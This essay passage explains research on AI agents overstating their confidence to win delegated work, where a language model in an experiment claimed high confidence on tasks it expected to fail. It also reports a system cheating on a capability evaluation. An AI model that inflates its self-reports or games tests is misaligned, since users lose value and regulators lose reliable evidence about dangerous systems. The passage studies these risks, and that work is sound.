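People increasingly ask AI systems how sure they are before deciding whether to give them a task. The system's stated confidence is then an input, and the system may gain from inflating it. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can either do a task herself, which always succeeds, or pay an AI agent that may fail. Success is worth *r* to her, doing the work herself costs *e*, and the agent's fee is *c*. If the agent's chance of success is ρ, she should delegate when

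$$r\rho-c > r-e \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho > 1-\frac{e-c}{r}$$

Suppose a person can do a task herself or delegate it to an agent, which she pays even if it fails. If success is worth $100 to her, doing the work herself costs $40 and the agent's fee is $10, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent can detect whether the task is easy or hard for it, but she sees only its report of high or low confidence. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she learns how well it does only if she delegates.

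Arghal and colleagues prove that, when there are two rounds, a self-interested agent won't always report honestly. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. The agent would then lose nothing by claiming high confidence on a hard task, so it would start to overstate its confidence.

How often it bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always claims high confidence. Suppose instead that one failure would lose it the next fee. With a weight of δ on the current fee and 1 − δ on the next, it bluffs on every hard task if

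$$\delta c > (1-\delta)(1-\rho^-)\,c$$

where ρ<sup>−</sup> is its chance of success on a hard task. The left side is what it gains from the current fee and the right side is what it expects to lose later. If a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, the agent always bluffs when δ is above about 0.44. Below that it bluffs only some of the time. It may even claim low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

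Arghal and colleagues then used a language model as the agent, with a simulated user. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from the incentives rather than a mistake about its ability.

| Prediction for a self-interested agent | What the language model did |
|---|---|
| It will not always be honest | Claimed high confidence on 56% of tasks that it knew it would probably fail |
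| Where bluffing always pays, it always bluffs | Bluffed 72% of the time |
| Caring more about the current fee increases bluffing only if its reputation is fragile | Bluffing rose by about 12 percentage points when its reputation was fragile and 16 when it was secure |
| It rarely hides high confidence | Claimed low confidence on under 2% of tasks it would probably complete |

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, probably because it underestimated the payoff from bluffing rather than because it was more honest. It estimated that the user would accept a high report 68% of the time, but she always accepted it. It also underestimated how secure its reputation was. Given those estimates, it nearly always chose the report with the higher expected payoff. A model that judged the user more accurately might therefore bluff more.

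The incentives also affected the model's reports on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. When asked directly, it was right 87% of the time when it claimed at least 90% confidence. When it stood to gain from delegation, its accuracy at that confidence level fell to 74%.

In the simulated game, a user who took the model's reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Knowing exactly how often the model bluffed would recover 29% of this loss by helping her read the reports correctly. The other 71% would remain because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to recover it. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the recoverable part is misallocation and the rest is lost information.

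These results show that teaching a system to estimate its chances accurately doesn't ensure that it will report them accurately if it gains from reporting something else. They come from a model given a reason to bluff, so they don't measure how often AI systems in everyday use do so.

### When an AI system cheats on its test

An institution that doubts an AI system's description of its own ability can test the system, but the system may cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates their time horizons. A time horizon of ten hours means that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

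The higher figure is about 24 times the lower. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any system with a horizon above 100 hours, the same test could lead it to require them or not, depending mainly on what the evaluator counted as success. Unlike the simulated hiring experiments, this test involved a real model, but it did not involve ordinary use. Cheating on a task also does not show that the model was trying to influence decisions about it.

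Counting every cheated task as a failure is a cautious way to judge whether a system can do useful work, but less so for a regulator who wants to know whether the system is dangerous. A system that cheated might have been able to do the task properly, so a low horizon could lead the regulator to pass a dangerous system as safe.
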